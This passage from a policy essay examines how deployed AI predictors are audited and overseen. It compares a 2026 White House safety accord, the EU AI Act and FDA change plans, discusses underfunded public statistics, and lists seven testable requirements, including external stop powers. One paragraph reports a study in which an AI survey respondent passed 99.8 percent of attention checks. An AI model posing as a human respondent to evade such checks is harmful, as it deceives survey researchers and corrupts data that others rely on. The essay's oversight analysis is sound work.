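In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 3 December, the White House published dates for carrying it out, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

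The auditors have no deadline, and none of the five commitments mentions measuring what happens to people who use or are affected by the models. An auditor could confirm that the team exists, the timetable is public and the committee has met without examining any outcomes. Another difficulty, which Cotra raises, is that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. An auditor can check a company against a standard only if the standard defines what counts as failing.

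The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, and to report serious incidents. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device describe in advance the changes it plans to make after approval, and how it will test them and assess their effects. Such a plan is optional, although Gasser and colleagues describe it as a requirement. Manufacturers have a reason to submit one, because the listed changes then don't each need a new application.

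| Rule | Who does the measuring | Must some outcomes be free of the model's influence? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | the company, with an auditor it hires | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the provider, partly with data from users of the system | No, but systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops |
| FDA change plans | the manufacturer | No |

The European clause comes closest, but a provider might satisfy it by keeping a model's own outputs out of its training data. That would not help a hospital whose alert changes which patients go into shock. Under the Act's general monitoring duty, the provider could collect data from a holdout, but it could also rely entirely on outcomes the system has influenced.

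### Instruments that everyone shares

Many predictors depend on measurements that no single company would pay for, such as price indices, employment figures, opinion surveys and weather observations. We would also need these measurements to detect the slow failures described by Christiano and by Kulveit and colleagues. The programs that collect them have had difficulties recently.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published no consumer price index for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped its staff from collecting prices and they couldn't collect most of them afterwards. In filtering theory terms, the reading was lost rather than delayed. Earlier that year, the bureau had stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked the resources.

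Weather observation had similar trouble in March 2025, when the US National Weather Service, short of staff, suspended balloon launches at Omaha and Rapid City and cut several other stations from two launches a day to one. Losing two stations in a dense network may barely affect forecasts, but the withholding experiments suggest that larger cuts would do more harm and that learned weather models would not make up for the lost data.

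AI caused none of these losses, but it threatens surveys directly. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that kept a consistent identity and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, which survey firms use to screen out careless or automated answers. The study did not measure how many real surveys already contain such respondents.

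Even a small share of automated answers could distort a survey. If people are evenly divided on a question and 5 percent of the answers come from programs that always choose "yes", 52.5 percent of the answers will be "yes". That error is about as large as the usual margin of error in a poll of 1,500 people, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it. Automated answers also break the third condition of independence if the survey serves as ground truth for a model of public opinion, because the model would be scored partly against answers from similar models. Survey firms can reduce the problem by contacting randomly chosen households by post or in person, which is much more expensive than recruiting volunteers online.

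Everyone benefits from these instruments, whether they pay or not, so the case for public funding is strong. A charge on companies that build predictors from public data could help fund them. But a government has an interest in what some of the readings show, too. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and alleged without evidence that the figures were rigged.

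No single body can safely own the measurement. A developer wants good scores, a hired evaluator wants to be hired again, and a government wants good news before an election. It is safer to divide the work so that one body samples the cases, another takes the measurements and keeps the records, and a third can stop the deployment. Public statistical agencies need similar protection, with fixed publication dates and funding that doesn't depend on the results. However, dividing the work lets each body blame another for a failure, and every handover takes time, which matters when the error grows quickly.

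### Requirements that an inspector could test

A regulator could turn these points into conditions that a deployed predictor either meets or fails:

1. The operator names the outcome that matters, who records it, and any important effect that nobody measures. An inspector picks 20 records at random and traces each one back to the original event. Neither the predictor nor its developer may have been able to alter any of them.
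2. An outside body draws the cases for measurement at random, after the operator has locked the predictions. If a holdout would be dangerous, the operator uses another method and states which influence of the predictor remains in the data.
3. The operator has withheld readings from the predictor in a test, while still recording them, to find out how fast its error grows. In use, readings must arrive soon enough, including any delay, to keep the error below a limit set in advance.
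4. The inspector plants known errors in a copy of the incoming records without telling the operator how many. The operator's checks must catch an agreed share, such as 18 out of 20.
5. Somebody outside the developer has the power to stop the predictor when the readings pass a written limit, and has done so successfully in a drill.
6. The evaluator publishes its findings, its methods and a list of what it had to leave out. A public body with no commercial interest in the result can see the omitted evidence in confidence.
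7. Approval of each measure that people could game expires after a fixed period, unless a fuller check of outcomes shows that the measure still tracks them.
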